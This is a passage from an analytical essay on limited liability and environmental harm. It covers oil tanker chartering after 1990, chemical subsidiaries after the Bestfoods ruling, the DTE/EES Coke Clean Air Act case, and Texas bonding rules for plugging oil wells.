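Shell seemed to be preparing for something similar. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a June 1990 news report that it planned to have independent contractors carry its crude oil, which they interpret as an attempt to insulate itself from liability for spills. But Shell also had ordinary commercial reasons to hire ships. Oil producers had abandoned their long-term supply contracts with refiners, so refiners needed fewer tankers of their own, and their share of tanker capacity fell from about 35% in 1972 to 15% in 1993. Brooks reports that Shell also announced it would stop calling at US ports, yet continued to charter ships for voyages there. Chartering means hiring someone else's ship, so this is consistent with the plan to use contractors, but it doesn't show whether Shell used them more than before or chose poorer ones.

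Congress tried to keep out companies that could pay nothing. An operator needed a certificate of financial responsibility, which the Coast Guard issued to those with enough wealth or insurance to meet the federal limit. The certificate did not guarantee payment above that limit, even where state law had no cap. The old, much lower requirements also remained in force until 1994. Some owners then found that changing a ship's operator let them apply under the old rules and gain up to three more years. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 new applications a month, but in December 1994 it received 615.

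### Brooks's explanation

Brooks tested the view, based partly on Ringleb and Wiggins, that the large oil companies had turned to carriers that couldn't pay. He quotes Ringleb and Wiggins's own figure of a 20% increase in small corporations directly from their article.

His explanation starts from vicarious liability, which is liability for harm that someone else causes. Suppose a shipping job is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if there is an accident, which causes 1,000 in damage. Careful work costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident. Careless work costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance. An oil company that can pay damages in full works carefully and expects a profit of 79, which is expected revenue of 99 less 10 for care and 10 for expected damages.

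A contractor with assets of 500 pays only about half the damage, so it works carelessly. The two firms together then expect 86, which is 98 less 2 for care and 10 for damages. Contracting out gains them 7 at the victims' expense. But if there is a probability q that the oil company has to pay what the contractor can't, part of this gain disappears:

| Damage in an accident | Profit if the oil company does the work | Joint profit with a contractor | Contracting out is worthwhile if |
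|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 86 − 10q | q is below 70% |
| 2,000 | 69 | 86 − 30q | q is below about 57% |

Brooks's example does not support his conclusion that greater liability discourages contracting out whenever q is above zero. The break-even point does fall as the damage rises, but the gain from contracting out can still grow. When the damage doubles, the gain goes from 7 − 10q to 17 − 30q, so if q is 20%, it rises from 5 to 11. The careless contractor has twice as many accidents, so an oil company that expects to pay for fewer than half of them benefits from contracting out, and benefits more as the damage rises. Greater liability brings the work back in-house only if the company is quite likely to pay for the contractor's accidents.

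The federal Act made owners and operators of ships liable, but not the owners of the cargo. Brooks gives several reasons why an oil company might still have to pay. Florida and some other states made cargo owners liable too, although Florida excused them if the carrier met the state's financial requirements. One entrepreneur offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for 10 cents a barrel, but a New York court later held a broker liable for a spill even though the broker said it had never owned the oil.

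Courts could also hold a company liable for controlling its contractor. In a case against Standard Oil of California, the safety manuals it had given its contractor served as evidence of control. Similar material had helped Allied in the Kepone case, because it showed that Allied had warned Life Science. Robert Sand, Allied's in-house lawyer, told the 1995 panel that anyone who gives toxic work to a small company should watch it "like a hawk". But close supervision can make a customer liable, just as it can make a parent company liable.

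### Who carried the oil

Brooks obtained US Army Corps of Engineers records of oil shipments within the United States from 1982 to 1996. He used them to calculate the share carried by roughly the 20 largest oil companies, which he calls the majors, and used other records to find their share of the US-registered tanker fleet.

| Year | Crude shipped by water (million tons) | Carried by the majors (million tons) | Majors' share of crude | Majors' share of tanker capacity |
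|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 199.2 | 55.5 | 27.9% | 31% |
| 1989 | 181.8 | 52.4 | 28.8% | 31% |
| 1990 | 176.2 | 109.5 | 62.2% | 30% |
| 1993 | 147.5 | 99.4 | 67.4% | 34% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 85.5 | 66.7% | 42% |

The majors carried far more of the oil themselves, the opposite of what the industry had predicted. Brooks compared them with large oil companies in the United Kingdom, where the law had been similar before 1990 and did not change. Between 1989 and 1990, the majors' tanker shipments rose by 114% in the United States, compared with 12% in the United Kingdom, where the increase had disappeared by 1991. A switch to pipelines does not explain the change, because the split between pipelines and ships in the United States stayed fairly steady from 1989 to 1992.

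The jump in 1990 is too large and too early for the Act alone to explain, because President George H. W. Bush did not sign it until August. Even if the majors' share had risen from 29% to 100% at that point, it would have averaged only about 55% for the year, assuming steady shipments. The Exxon Valdez spill may have led them to act earlier, but their share had barely changed in 1989. They would also have had to double their shipments without a larger share of the fleet. Or the forms may have begun naming a different company as the operator of some ships. The Corps would not release figures for individual firms, so Brooks could not trace the change ship by ship.

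The fleet figures are easier to believe, and they show a slower change. Between 1990 and 1996 the majors' capacity fell by about an eighth, while that of other owners roughly halved, so the figures don't mean that the majors were buying ships. Brooks suggests that many small companies that could not pay damages left the market, but also argues that independent carriers stayed. His evidence that they stayed comes mainly from well-known independents calling at US ports between 1989 and 1991, so both claims could be true of different firms at different times.

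Other pressures on small owners could have produced the same pattern. The Act required tankers to have double hulls by 2010, which added 15–20% to the cost of building a ship, and small owners may have found this harder to finance. Shipments of domestic crude were also falling, and an oil company with less to move has reason to fill its own tankers before hiring others. In the world fleet, by contrast, the majors' share fell from 13% in 1989 to 9% in 1997. Brooks's shipment figures cover only domestic trade, about 65% of it from Alaska, so they are weak evidence about imports, which foreign ships could carry.

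Some companies said they wanted control over their shipping. ARCO cited the benefits of owning its ships when it announced that it would carry all its own oil, and a Chevron representative told Brooks that managing its own transport was the best way to reduce the risk of liability for a spill. But Ashland sold its Great Lakes tanker business because of the new law, and Amoco left the tanker market after the Act passed.

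Spills fell, although they had been predicted to increase. Tankers and barges spilled an average of about 3.7 million gallons a year from 1982 to 1988, and about 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996. Stricter inspections and lower domestic shipments may account for some of the decline, so it doesn't show that oil companies run ships more safely than contractors do. Brooks found no evidence that either was better at it.

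Brooks's figures are good evidence against a general move to independent carriers within the United States. However, he counted a company's shipping subsidiaries as part of the company, so his figures do not show that the majors left all their assets open to claims. Many oil companies moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries after the Act, often under unrelated names. Exxon renamed its shipping subsidiary SeaRiver, giving the Act as one reason but denying that it was trying to avoid liability. Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. With a separate subsidiary, an oil company could keep running its own ships while trying to protect its refineries and oil fields from claims.

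## Chemical subsidiaries after the Bestfoods ruling of 1998

How well a subsidiary protects its parent depends on what the courts will make the parent pay for. Until 1998, US federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for land its subsidiary had polluted, so the parent's liability depended on where the plant was. In *Bestfoods* the Supreme Court set one national rule, which greatly reduced parents' liability in some states and changed it much less in others. If limited liability makes companies careless, subsidiaries in the states where parents gained the most protection should then have increased their pollution relative to subsidiaries elsewhere.

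The case arose under the Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980 after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial landfill at Love Canal in Niagara Falls. The law makes the "owners or operators" of a toxic site pay for cleaning it up, even if the site closed long ago. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) gives an average cleanup cost of $43m for sites on the federal priority list. The cleanup of Love Canal took 21 years and cost $400m. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has claimed far more from some companies, including $4.8bn from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6bn from Asarco. Both filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

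### What the Court decided

The federal government wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up waste from a plant that had belonged to Ott Chemical, a CPC subsidiary that no longer existed. Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*, explain that the government can reach a parent either by piercing the corporate veil or by showing that the parent is directly liable because it operated the plant itself. The appeals courts disagreed about how much involvement made a parent an operator. Akey and Appel sort them by the test they used:

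| Test | Appeals courts | A parent was liable as an operator if |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | Fourth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits | It had the power to control the subsidiary's activities |
| Actual control | First, Second, Third and Eleventh Circuits | The subsidiary did not act independently, for example because the parent took part in its daily business |
| Veil piercing | The other circuits | It had abused the separate company, for example through fraud |

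A parent company might be able to order its subsidiary to line a waste pond but leave the decision to the subsidiary's managers. Before 1998, that parent might have had to pay for a cleanup in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, but not in Michigan, which is in the Sixth.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both broader tests. A parent is an operator only if it takes part in running the plant itself, in matters such as disposing of waste or complying with environmental rules, and controlling the subsidiary is not enough. The parent can appoint the subsidiary's directors, monitor its results, approve its budget and set general policies without becoming liable.

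The Court also described three ways a parent could exceed normal oversight. The parent might run the plant in place of its subsidiary, or alongside it in a kind of joint venture. A manager with a post in both companies might serve the parent while claiming to act for the subsidiary. Or an employee of the parent with no post in the subsidiary might direct work at the plant. The Court's test was whether such actions are "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight".

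This rule may have slightly increased parents' exposure to liability in the veil-piercing circuits. Courts there had held a parent liable only if it abused the corporate form, and after *Bestfoods* they could also hold it liable for running the plant. But most of the change was in the other circuits, where ordinary supervision could no longer make a parent liable.

### What the protected subsidiaries did

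Akey and Appel used the ruling as a natural experiment. The treated plants, about half the sample, were in the ability-to-control and actual-control circuits, and the comparison plants were in the veil-piercing circuits. The government usually brings a Superfund claim where the plant is, so a parent could not change which rule applied by registering a company in another state.

The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories above a certain size report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants per company and 3.9 chemicals per plant. Chemical manufacturers made up about a quarter of the sample, and many of the other plants made metal products or transportation equipment. Akey and Appel focused on releases into the ground, such as waste put in landfills or injected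 into wells, because Superfund claims are mostly about contaminated land.

Akey and Appel compared changes over time in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a parent owns a plant in Georgia, where its protection increased, and another in Tennessee, where it did not. If ground releases after 1998 fall by 3% in Georgia and by 10% in Tennessee, the method attributes the 7-percentage-point gap to the ruling. They also allowed for lasting differences between plants, changes affecting a particular chemical, and changes affecting everything a parent owned. A parent that cut spending at all its plants in a bad year would therefore not produce a false result.

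In the five years after *Bestfoods*, ground releases at the treated plants rose by about 5% to 9% relative to the control plants. Some treated plants put more of the same chemicals into the ground, and others started putting new ones there. The effect was particularly strong where the parent was publicly traded.

The plants also did less to prevent pollution. Changes to the production process, such as modifying equipment to create less waste, became 15% to 17% less common at the treated plants. Akey and Appel found no change in measures that sound cheaper, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, roughly as one would expect if parents had become less willing to pay for equipment.

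The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts. Suppose a $3m liner under a waste pond would cut the chance of a $43m cleanup from 20% to 10%, saving $4.3m on average. The liner is worth buying if the parent has to pay whatever its subsidiary cannot. But if the parent is protected and the subsidiary has only $20m, the group can lose at most $20m, so the liner saves it just $2m and is not worth buying. A subsidiary with $100m could pay for the whole cleanup, so the group would still buy the liner.

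The effect also came mainly from parents that already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress. Akey and Appel suggest that such companies may skip pollution controls to free up money for more immediate needs. Releases also rose most at companies whose executives' pay gained more from swings in the share price. Such pay gives executives a reason to accept a small chance of a large loss.

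Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the time of the oral arguments, shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% more than expected. The affected subsidiaries became more likely to have a poor credit score. More of them may also have gone out of business, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### Less care, but no more production

Akey and Appel found that the protected subsidiaries took less care, but they did not find the increase in dangerous activity that Shavell's model also predicts. Output and employment at the treated plants barely changed relative to the control plants, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. They argue that this is because the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution are often fixed. A waste pond needs a liner whether the factory makes 1,000 tons or 1,100, so saving on the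 liner does not make the extra 100 tons cheaper to produce.

The production figures also count against the idea that parents moved work to the newly protected plants. If a parent had moved production from Tennessee to Georgia, output and jobs in Georgia should have risen compared with Tennessee. The study followed plants that already existed, so it provides little evidence on whether parents formed new subsidiaries to hold their hazardous work. Ringleb and Wiggins, by contrast, looked for new small firms. Akey and Appel provide much better evidence that protected subsidiaries are less careful, but almost none that hazardous activity moves into them.

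The 5% to 9% figure could overstate the extra pollution, because it is a difference between two groups and part of it could come from control plants becoming cleaner. A parent with a fixed budget for pollution controls might spend less in Georgia and more in Tennessee, which would make the gap larger than the increase in its total pollution. The gap would also overstate the increase if the slightly greater exposure to liability in the veil-piercing circuits made parents there more careful.

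In 1997, before the ruling, the two groups had similar emissions, employment and credit scores, but the treated plants did more to prevent pollution. That fits the theory, since their parent companies had more to lose at the time. But part of the later fall may have happened simply because the two groups were becoming more alike.

Plants report their own releases, but this is probably a smaller problem. They can be penalized for false reports, while the reporting law does not penalize high emissions, and an EPA audit found that plants' estimates were within 3% of the auditors' in most industries. A more important limit is that Akey and Appel measured pounds of routine waste rather than harm. How carefully a subsidiary handles routine waste may be a poor guide to how carefully it guards against a rare explosion.

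Akey and Appel note that the EPA could also have become reluctant to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries once it had little chance of collecting from their parents. Some of the extra pollution might then have come from weaker enforcement. The ruling would still be the cause, but a regulator could correct that part of the increase by bringing more cases.

### Polluting plants at the bottom of the corporate group

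Large companies often own subsidiaries that own further subsidiaries. In 2013 Dow Chemical had 33 subsidiaries with US headquarters, arranged in five layers. *Sweeping it under the rug* (Lee and Bansal, 2024) examines where pollution takes place within such groups. It covers about 7,400 US establishments belonging to the 67 largest US-based chemical manufacturing groups. An establishment is a single physical location, so the sample includes offices as well as factories.

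Lee and Bansal found that groups tended to do their pollution-intensive work in the lower layers. The tendency was stronger when either the parent's home state or the state where the subsidiary operated had stricter environmental regulation. They argue that parents put the work there to protect themselves from regulators. They describe this as an alternative to sending the work abroad or hiring an outside firm, which Barney and colleagues had studied.

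A single subsidiary already limits its parent's liability, but according to Lee and Bansal, extra layers can help the parent by adding legal and organisational complexity. To hold the parent liable, a claimant usually has to show that the parent was heavily involved in the subsidiary's business, which may be harder when there are several companies between the two.

But the association does not show why the polluting plants are in the lower layers. Lee and Bansal report that companies began to build more layers after 1986, when Congress removed a tax on moving capital from subsidiaries to their parents. Acquisitions could produce the same pattern. When a group buys a chemical company that already keeps its plants in subsidiaries, those plants end up at least two layers below the new parent, even if nobody at either company considered liability. Headquarters offices also pollute very little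 and naturally belong to the company at the top.

The link with strict regulation is harder to explain in these ways, and it is Lee and Bansal's best evidence. Still, states with much heavy industry may have both stricter rules and more old, complicated groups that grew through acquisitions. A stronger test would follow the same groups as a state tightened its rules and see whether they moved plants into lower subsidiaries.

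Lee and Bansal also suggest that plants far from the parent pollute more than those close to it, building on a 2012 study by Prechel and Zheng that found that groups with more layers polluted more. Prechel and Zheng offered two explanations but could not determine which was right. A parent might neglect its distant subsidiaries because its liability is limited, or a complicated structure might make it hard for a well-meaning parent to see what its subsidiaries were doing. Making the parent liable would give a negligent parent a reason to change, but a parent that couldn't see its distant plants would first need to simplify the group or improve its reporting.

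### EES Coke and its three parents

A recent case shows that several layers of subsidiaries may not protect the companies above from liability if those companies take part in running the plant. EES Coke Battery owns a plant on Zug Island, near Detroit, that bakes coal in 85 ovens to make coke for steelmaking. It is owned through a chain of four companies: a holding company, DTE Energy Services, DTE Energy Resources and, at the top, DTE Energy Company.

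The ovens give off a gas that the plant can burn as fuel, which releases sulfur dioxide. In 2014 Michigan's environmental regulator approved EES Coke's request to remove a limit on burning the gas in the ovens. The EPA later decided that the change had raised emissions enough to require a stricter permit under the Clean Air Act. The plant is in an area that fails federal standards for sulfur dioxide, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Orders EES Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act*. The government sued EES Coke in 2022 and later added the three DTE companies as defendants, but not the holding company.

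In February 2026, after a two-week trial, Judge Gershwin Drain held all three liable along with EES Coke. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) applied the test from *Bestfoods*, asking what each company had done at the plant:

| Company | Conduct that made it an operator |
|---|---|
| DTE Energy Services | Its employees ran the plant from day to day, made the final decision to seek the 2014 permit, chose the coal blend that largely determined sulfur emissions, and decided in 2015 not to install equipment to remove sulfur |
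| DTE Energy Resources | Its employees prepared the permit applications, handled environmental compliance and dealt with the EPA |
| DTE Energy Company | It managed all of EES Coke's cash, and its approval was necessary for large capital projects and some gas sales |

EES Coke had no employees and no bank account. Sharing managers with a parent is normal and would not have been enough to make the parent liable, but nobody worked for EES Coke alone. Drain concluded that the plant could not function without the DTE companies' control and that they operated it in EES Coke's place.

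DTE Energy Services had run the plant under a management contract since 2008. Drain decided that the contract did not protect the company, because the Clean Air Act applies to anyone who operates a source of pollution, with or without a contract. DTE Energy Resources had no contract covering the plant until 2017, so its employees who worked on the earlier permits had acted only for their own company. They resemble the Supreme Court's example of a parent's employee who has no post in the subsidiary but directs work at its plant.

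The case against DTE Energy Company looks weaker. The Supreme Court had listed supervising a subsidiary's finances and capital budget among the normal activities of a parent. Sweeping all of a subsidiary's cash into the parent's account goes further than supervision, but it involves far less control over operations than choosing the coal. Drain also relied on the fact that DTE Energy Company would have had to approve the sulfur equipment, which the defendants estimated in 2014 would cost $165m. But the employees who rejected the equipment worked for DTE Energy Services, and the appeals court for Michigan has held that having the power to act does not make a company an operator if the company doesn't use that power.

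The wording of the Clean Air Act may help the government on this point. The Act covers anyone who "owns, leases, operates, controls, or supervises" a source of pollution, while the Superfund law covers those who owned or operated a facility. Drain treated the two definitions as nearly identical. Sidley Austin's *Parent Company Liability Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) calls Drain's decision the first to apply the *Bestfoods* standard for direct parent liability to a Clean Air Act source, although Drain cited a 1998 appeals decision that had already used *Bestfoods* to interpret the Act.

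To stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions and keep the protection of *Bestfoods*, a parent company in any industry, including AI, would probably have to let the subsidiary's managers answer to the subsidiary's own board and spend money without the parent's approval. Many parents would find this expensive, and some would be alarmed at giving up that much control.

### What the parents' liability adds

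The court's *Final Judgment* (2026) ordered the four companies to pay the government a penalty of $100m, plus $1 for a failure to report. They also had to apply for the missing permits and spend at least $20m over seven years on projects to improve air quality nearby. These are statutory remedies, not damages for injured neighbours, so the ruling does not decide whether a resident with asthma could make the parent companies pay.

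EES Coke might just have been able to pay the penalty alone. A government expert estimated that it could pay $12.8m to $22m a year from its cash flow, or borrow $102.5m to $176.2m. But the penalty, the local projects and the sulfur equipment together would cost about $285m at the 2014 price, far more than either estimate. The expert also calculated that the companies had gained $46.4m to $99.1m by not installing pollution controls earlier, so the penalty was slightly larger than the highest estimate of their gain.

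The companies asked Drain to suspend the judgment while they appealed. Planet Detroit's *DTE appeals $100 million Zug Island pollution judgment* (2026) reports that they argued the permits would probably require controls so expensive that the plant would have to close. They also blamed the higher emissions on U.S. Steel, which had been taking less of the gas.

Drain refused in July to suspend the permit requirement, in the same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Without Prejudice Defendants' Motion to Approve Amount* (2026). He pointed out that any duty to install controls would arise only after the state issued the permits, probably after the appeal ended. He added that the judgment bound all four companies, which had a substantial ability to pay. A company with few assets can often say truthfully that it cannot afford safety measures, but this argument is much weaker when its parent companies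 are also liable.

The plant might still close even if its parent is liable. DTE could afford the controls and still decide that the plant was not worth the expense. In Shavell's model, closing it would be the right outcome if the plant was worth less to its owners and customers than it cost to run safely.

The appeal was still pending in November 2026. DTE denies direct responsibility for the violations, and three Sixth Circuit judges were due to hear arguments in December (Batcheller, 2026, *EPA, DTE Energy spar over Zug Island pollution*). The Justice Department has asked them to uphold the penalty (Law360, *Feds Urge 6th Circ. To Affirm $100M DTE Clean Air Act Penalty*). EES Coke has meanwhile applied for a new permit, which state officials were reviewing in mid-November (Tavares, 2026, *State reviews Zug Island coke plant's air quality permit application*).

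Some of the appeal has little to do with corporate structure. *DTE Energy attacks $100 million fine for Zug Island pollution on appeal* (Blitchok and Tavares, 2026) quotes DTE's lawyers as saying that Drain "crossed a line" by ordering the $20m of local projects to benefit people who had not sued. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. EES Coke Battery, LLC* (2026) describes a supporting brief that challenges the same order. The judges could cancel those projects and leave the parents liable for the penalty.

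The appeal judges could also clear DTE Energy Company of liability and uphold the rest of the ruling. The $123.5m bond that the companies offered as security during the appeal named only DTE Energy Company, so Drain asked them to revise it in case that company won and the others lost. The government could then still collect from two parents. Its expert estimated that DTE Energy Services could borrow about $392m and DTE Energy Resources about $685m, and either sum would cover the penalty several times over.

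## Texas oil and gas wells after operators had to post bonds

In the EES Coke case, the government could pursue rich parent companies. Most small oil operators in Texas have no such parent, so the state relies on mandatory bonds to make them pay for cleaning up their wells.

When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it by removing old equipment and sealing the hole at several depths so that oil, gas and polluted water cannot leak. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Unlike the cost of an accident, this cost is certain, and it comes due when the well no longer earns anything.

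An operator can therefore pump a well for years, pay out the proceeds and keep nothing back for plugging. Mason and Swanson called this looting, and it may not require a formal liquidation. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, the economist Sarah Armitage explains that some operators stop filing reports and disappear. Their wells become orphans, with no solvent or traceable company responsible for them. They generally stay unplugged until a government pays for the work. Regulators can fine an operator or take away its licence, but Armitage describes a persistent worry that a company under too much pressure will declare bankruptcy and abandon its wells.

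Texas has a claim on an insolvent operator's assets that ranks ahead of secured lenders, so the secured borrowing that LoPucki described should not defeat it. But Texas can collect nothing if the owners have already taken everything out of the company. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet said of a Texas pollution case, in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

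### The rule and its phased introduction

Texas had required bonds from some operators since 1991, and in June 2001 its legislature extended the requirement to all of them. An operator could meet it by depositing cash, providing a bank's letter of credit or buying a bond, which is a surety company's promise to pay the state if the operator fails to plug its wells. The operator pays the surety a premium and has to repay anything the surety pays out.

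The rule took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it renewed its annual licence, so the last ones had until February 2003. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, had assigned the renewal months, and operators could not change them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these staggered deadlines to compare output between operators that already had bonds and operators that didn't yet need them. Operators with different renewal months had been similar in output and number of leases. To study departures, orphaned wells and pollution, Boomhower compared Texas before and after the rule and used Louisiana as a check.

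The Commission's records covered 10,489 operators that produced oil or gas at some point between March 1997 and February 2008. Most were small. Before the rule, four-fifths had annual revenue below about $1.05m, and a fifth had less than $27,000, according to Boomhower's online appendix. The records linked only 1,175 operators, about 11%, to another operator through ownership, so most seem to have been independent firms. It was unknown whether the firms that Ringleb and Wiggins counted were independent. Counting related operators as one firm barely changed Boomhower's results.

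### Operators that left and leases that changed hands

The rule drove out many small operators and almost no large ones. Boomhower's estimates for operators that were already producing before 1997 show this most clearly:

| Operators by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
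| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Each year in the table starts in March, so the rule came in during the year labelled 2002. In Boomhower's main estimates, departures rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the comparison with Louisiana gives 7.5. Departures then stayed below their earlier level for years, so some of the operators that left would probably have done so soon anyway, although higher oil prices may also have helped the survivors.

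Many small operators sold their leases instead of posting bonds. In the year of the rule, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of operators went to a new, unrelated operator, compared with 9.0% in the years before and after. Among high-quality leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The largest operators' leases changed hands no more often than usual. The sales were concentrated in the renewal month and the two months before it, so they are hard to attribute to anything except the bond.

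Output from the smallest four-fifths of operators fell by about 5% when the bond requirement began to apply to them. Boomhower found that most of this production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and that some high-cost production stopped. The production that stopped may have cost society more than it was worth. This fits Shavell's prediction of excess activity, though Akey and Appel found no evidence of it at chemical plants.

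### Orphaned wells, violations and blowouts

After the rule, the number of wells abandoned by operators leaving the industry fell from about 8 to about 2.5 for every 100 leases they had run. The number of newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. When Boomhower gave more weight to operators with more leases, the orphaning rate fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest 80% of operators. The estimate is nearly the same whether the comparison covers one year or five years on each side of the rule.

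Violations of water-protection and plugging rules fell by about 25% across the state. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that the decline came from small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

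The fall in orphaned wells is the best evidence that the bonds worked. It began once departing operators had bonds, and it was concentrated among the small firms most likely to abandon their wells. The other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

The fall in blowouts is much weaker evidence about the effect of bonds. The bonds were for plugging wells, so they did not make operators insure against blowout damage. Boomhower also measured the fall from June 2001, nine months before anyone had to comply, and could not reliably match half of the blowouts to an operator. Drillers may have become more careful early in the hope of getting a cheaper bond, but better equipment could have produced the same fall.

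### How a bond removes the thin company's advantage

Suppose an old well will earn a large operator another $100,000 and will then cost $50,000 to plug. The large operator would pay up to $50,000 for it. A thin company is less efficient and would earn only $80,000, but it plans to abandon the well, so it can offer up to $80,000. Leaving interest aside, a bond changes the bidding as follows:

| Bond required | Most the large operator would pay | Most the thin company would pay | Buyer |
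|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $80,000 | Thin company |
| $2,500 | $50,000 | $77,500 | Thin company |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | Large operator |

The thin company loses its advantage once the bond exceeds $30,000, but a small operator that is really better at running old wells keeps its advantage. If that operator could earn $110,000 from the well, it would still win the well even if it had to post a full bond, because it could pay for the plugging and offer $60,000.

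The price of the bond matters as well as its size. The American Economic Association says that insurers set premiums according to a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental costs. A surety expects to lose little on an operator with plenty of assets and a history of plugging its wells. It may charge a company with few assets almost the full amount of the bond, or ask for cash as security, because that company's promise to repay is worth little.

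Requiring operators to hold a minimum amount of assets would protect less well against looting than requiring bonds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, reports that theory may favour minimum-asset rules where the injurer mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance where it mainly controls how bad the accident is. With wells, the cost of plugging is certain, and the danger is that the owners take the money out of the company first. A surety can still pay after they have done so.

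### Small operators that were careful

Some operators that would have plugged their wells may have left because they couldn't raise the money. For the smallest fifth of operators, a $25,000 cash deposit was nearly a year's revenue or more.

Armitage gives two reasons why a small operator might pay more for a bond. If the operator is more likely to go bankrupt, the higher price reflects a real cost and the market is working as it should. If the surety cannot tell careful small operators from careless ones, the careful ones pay too much, and some give up wells they could have run properly. Armitage calls the relative importance of the two reasons an open question.

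The American Economic Association reports that the small Texas drillers with the worst environmental records were the ones that left. This suggests that the sureties, or the operators themselves, were sorting by risk to some extent. But the finding is an average, so some careful operators may have left too.

Small producers also argue that they do useful work. In *Bipartisan bill to cap unplugged Texas oil wells*, an article about a 2025 proposal, the operator Josh Pollard called companies like his the "buzzards" of Texas oil, living off wells that larger firms no longer want. That business is valuable if they can run old wells more cheaply than a large firm could, but it is harder to defend if they save money mainly by never plugging the wells.

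### Bonds smaller than the cleanup

Texas set its bonds well below the cost of plugging. In testimony on a later bill, the Sierra Club put an individual bond at $2 per foot of depth, or $2,000 for a 1,000-foot well, while plugging had recently cost $23,000 on average. An operator could instead buy a blanket bond covering all its wells, at $25,000 for up to 10 wells and $250,000 for more than 100. For an operator with 500 wells, that came to $500 per well. McFarland noted in *RRC Sunset Review Part III* that the legislature had last revised the amounts in 1991.

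These small bonds had a surprisingly large effect, perhaps partly because the smallest operators had the least cash and the fewest wells over which to spread a blanket bond. In the example above, however, a $2,500 bond barely affects what the thin company can offer, so the Texas result does not show that a token bond is enough.

The right bond amount also depends on how much harm an unplugged well does. Boomhower estimated the harm at roughly $119,900 per well, of which $109,000 was the risk to groundwater, but advised caution because the figure rests on many strong assumptions. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi and Cilento, 2026) examines decommissioning work that cost about $145m across six states and estimates its benefits at only $30m to $40m. The paper also warns that the data are poor, and it finds that plugging the most polluting wells would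 usually be worthwhile. If plugging a particular well costs more than the harm it prevents, a bond that forces the operator to plug it wastes money.

### Ageing wells still go to weaker owners

The Texas rule moved leases towards larger firms in 2002, but wells usually pass to smaller ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. Excluding large mergers, about 8% of wells changed operator each year. Wells with less future revenue were more likely to be sold, and the buyer was on average smaller than the seller, except for the most valuable quarter of wells.

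Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that went from a large firm to a small one were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that stayed with a large firm. The sales did not greatly increase output, although wells sold to small firms were more likely to keep producing.

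Armitage accepts that the analysis does not fully isolate the effect of a sale. Owners may sell the wells that are hardest to plug, and buyers may leave wells idle in the hope of higher prices. Some buyers do seem to extend a well's life, as the industry argues. But buyers also plug fewer of the wells that have stopped producing, which is explained by avoiding the cost rather than by specialising in old wells. The figures combine four states, so they don't measure how well bonds worked in Texas, but the state's universal bond was in force for about two-thirds of the period.

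Several states are considering whether to require a larger bond when a well is sold. In the example, this would stop the thin company from outbidding the large operator but let the better small operator buy. Under section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code, an operator can also meet the bonding requirement with a fully prepaid insurance policy that stays with a particular well, cannot be cancelled, and pays out only once the well has been plugged. An owner with such a policy gains little by selling to a buyer who will disappear. But the policy is optional, and a company that plans to abandon its wells has no reason to choose it over a cheap blanket bond.

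### Reforms since 2025

Texas still had at least 12,000 orphaned wells and nearly 160,000 inactive ones in September 2026, according to *Texas Railroad Commission to update inactive well rules* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026). The state plugged a record 2,022 orphaned wells in 2026 (EcoPortal, *Texas supera en un 18,9 % su meta de sellado de pozos huérfanos*, 2026). At that rate, plugging the remaining orphaned wells would take about six years, even if operators abandoned no more.

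A 2025 Texas law requires operators to plug a well after 15 years of inactivity. Previously they could postpone the work indefinitely. But an operator that cannot afford to plug a well can ask for an extension until 2042, so the companies with the least money can get the most time, and their owners have longer to withdraw what remains.

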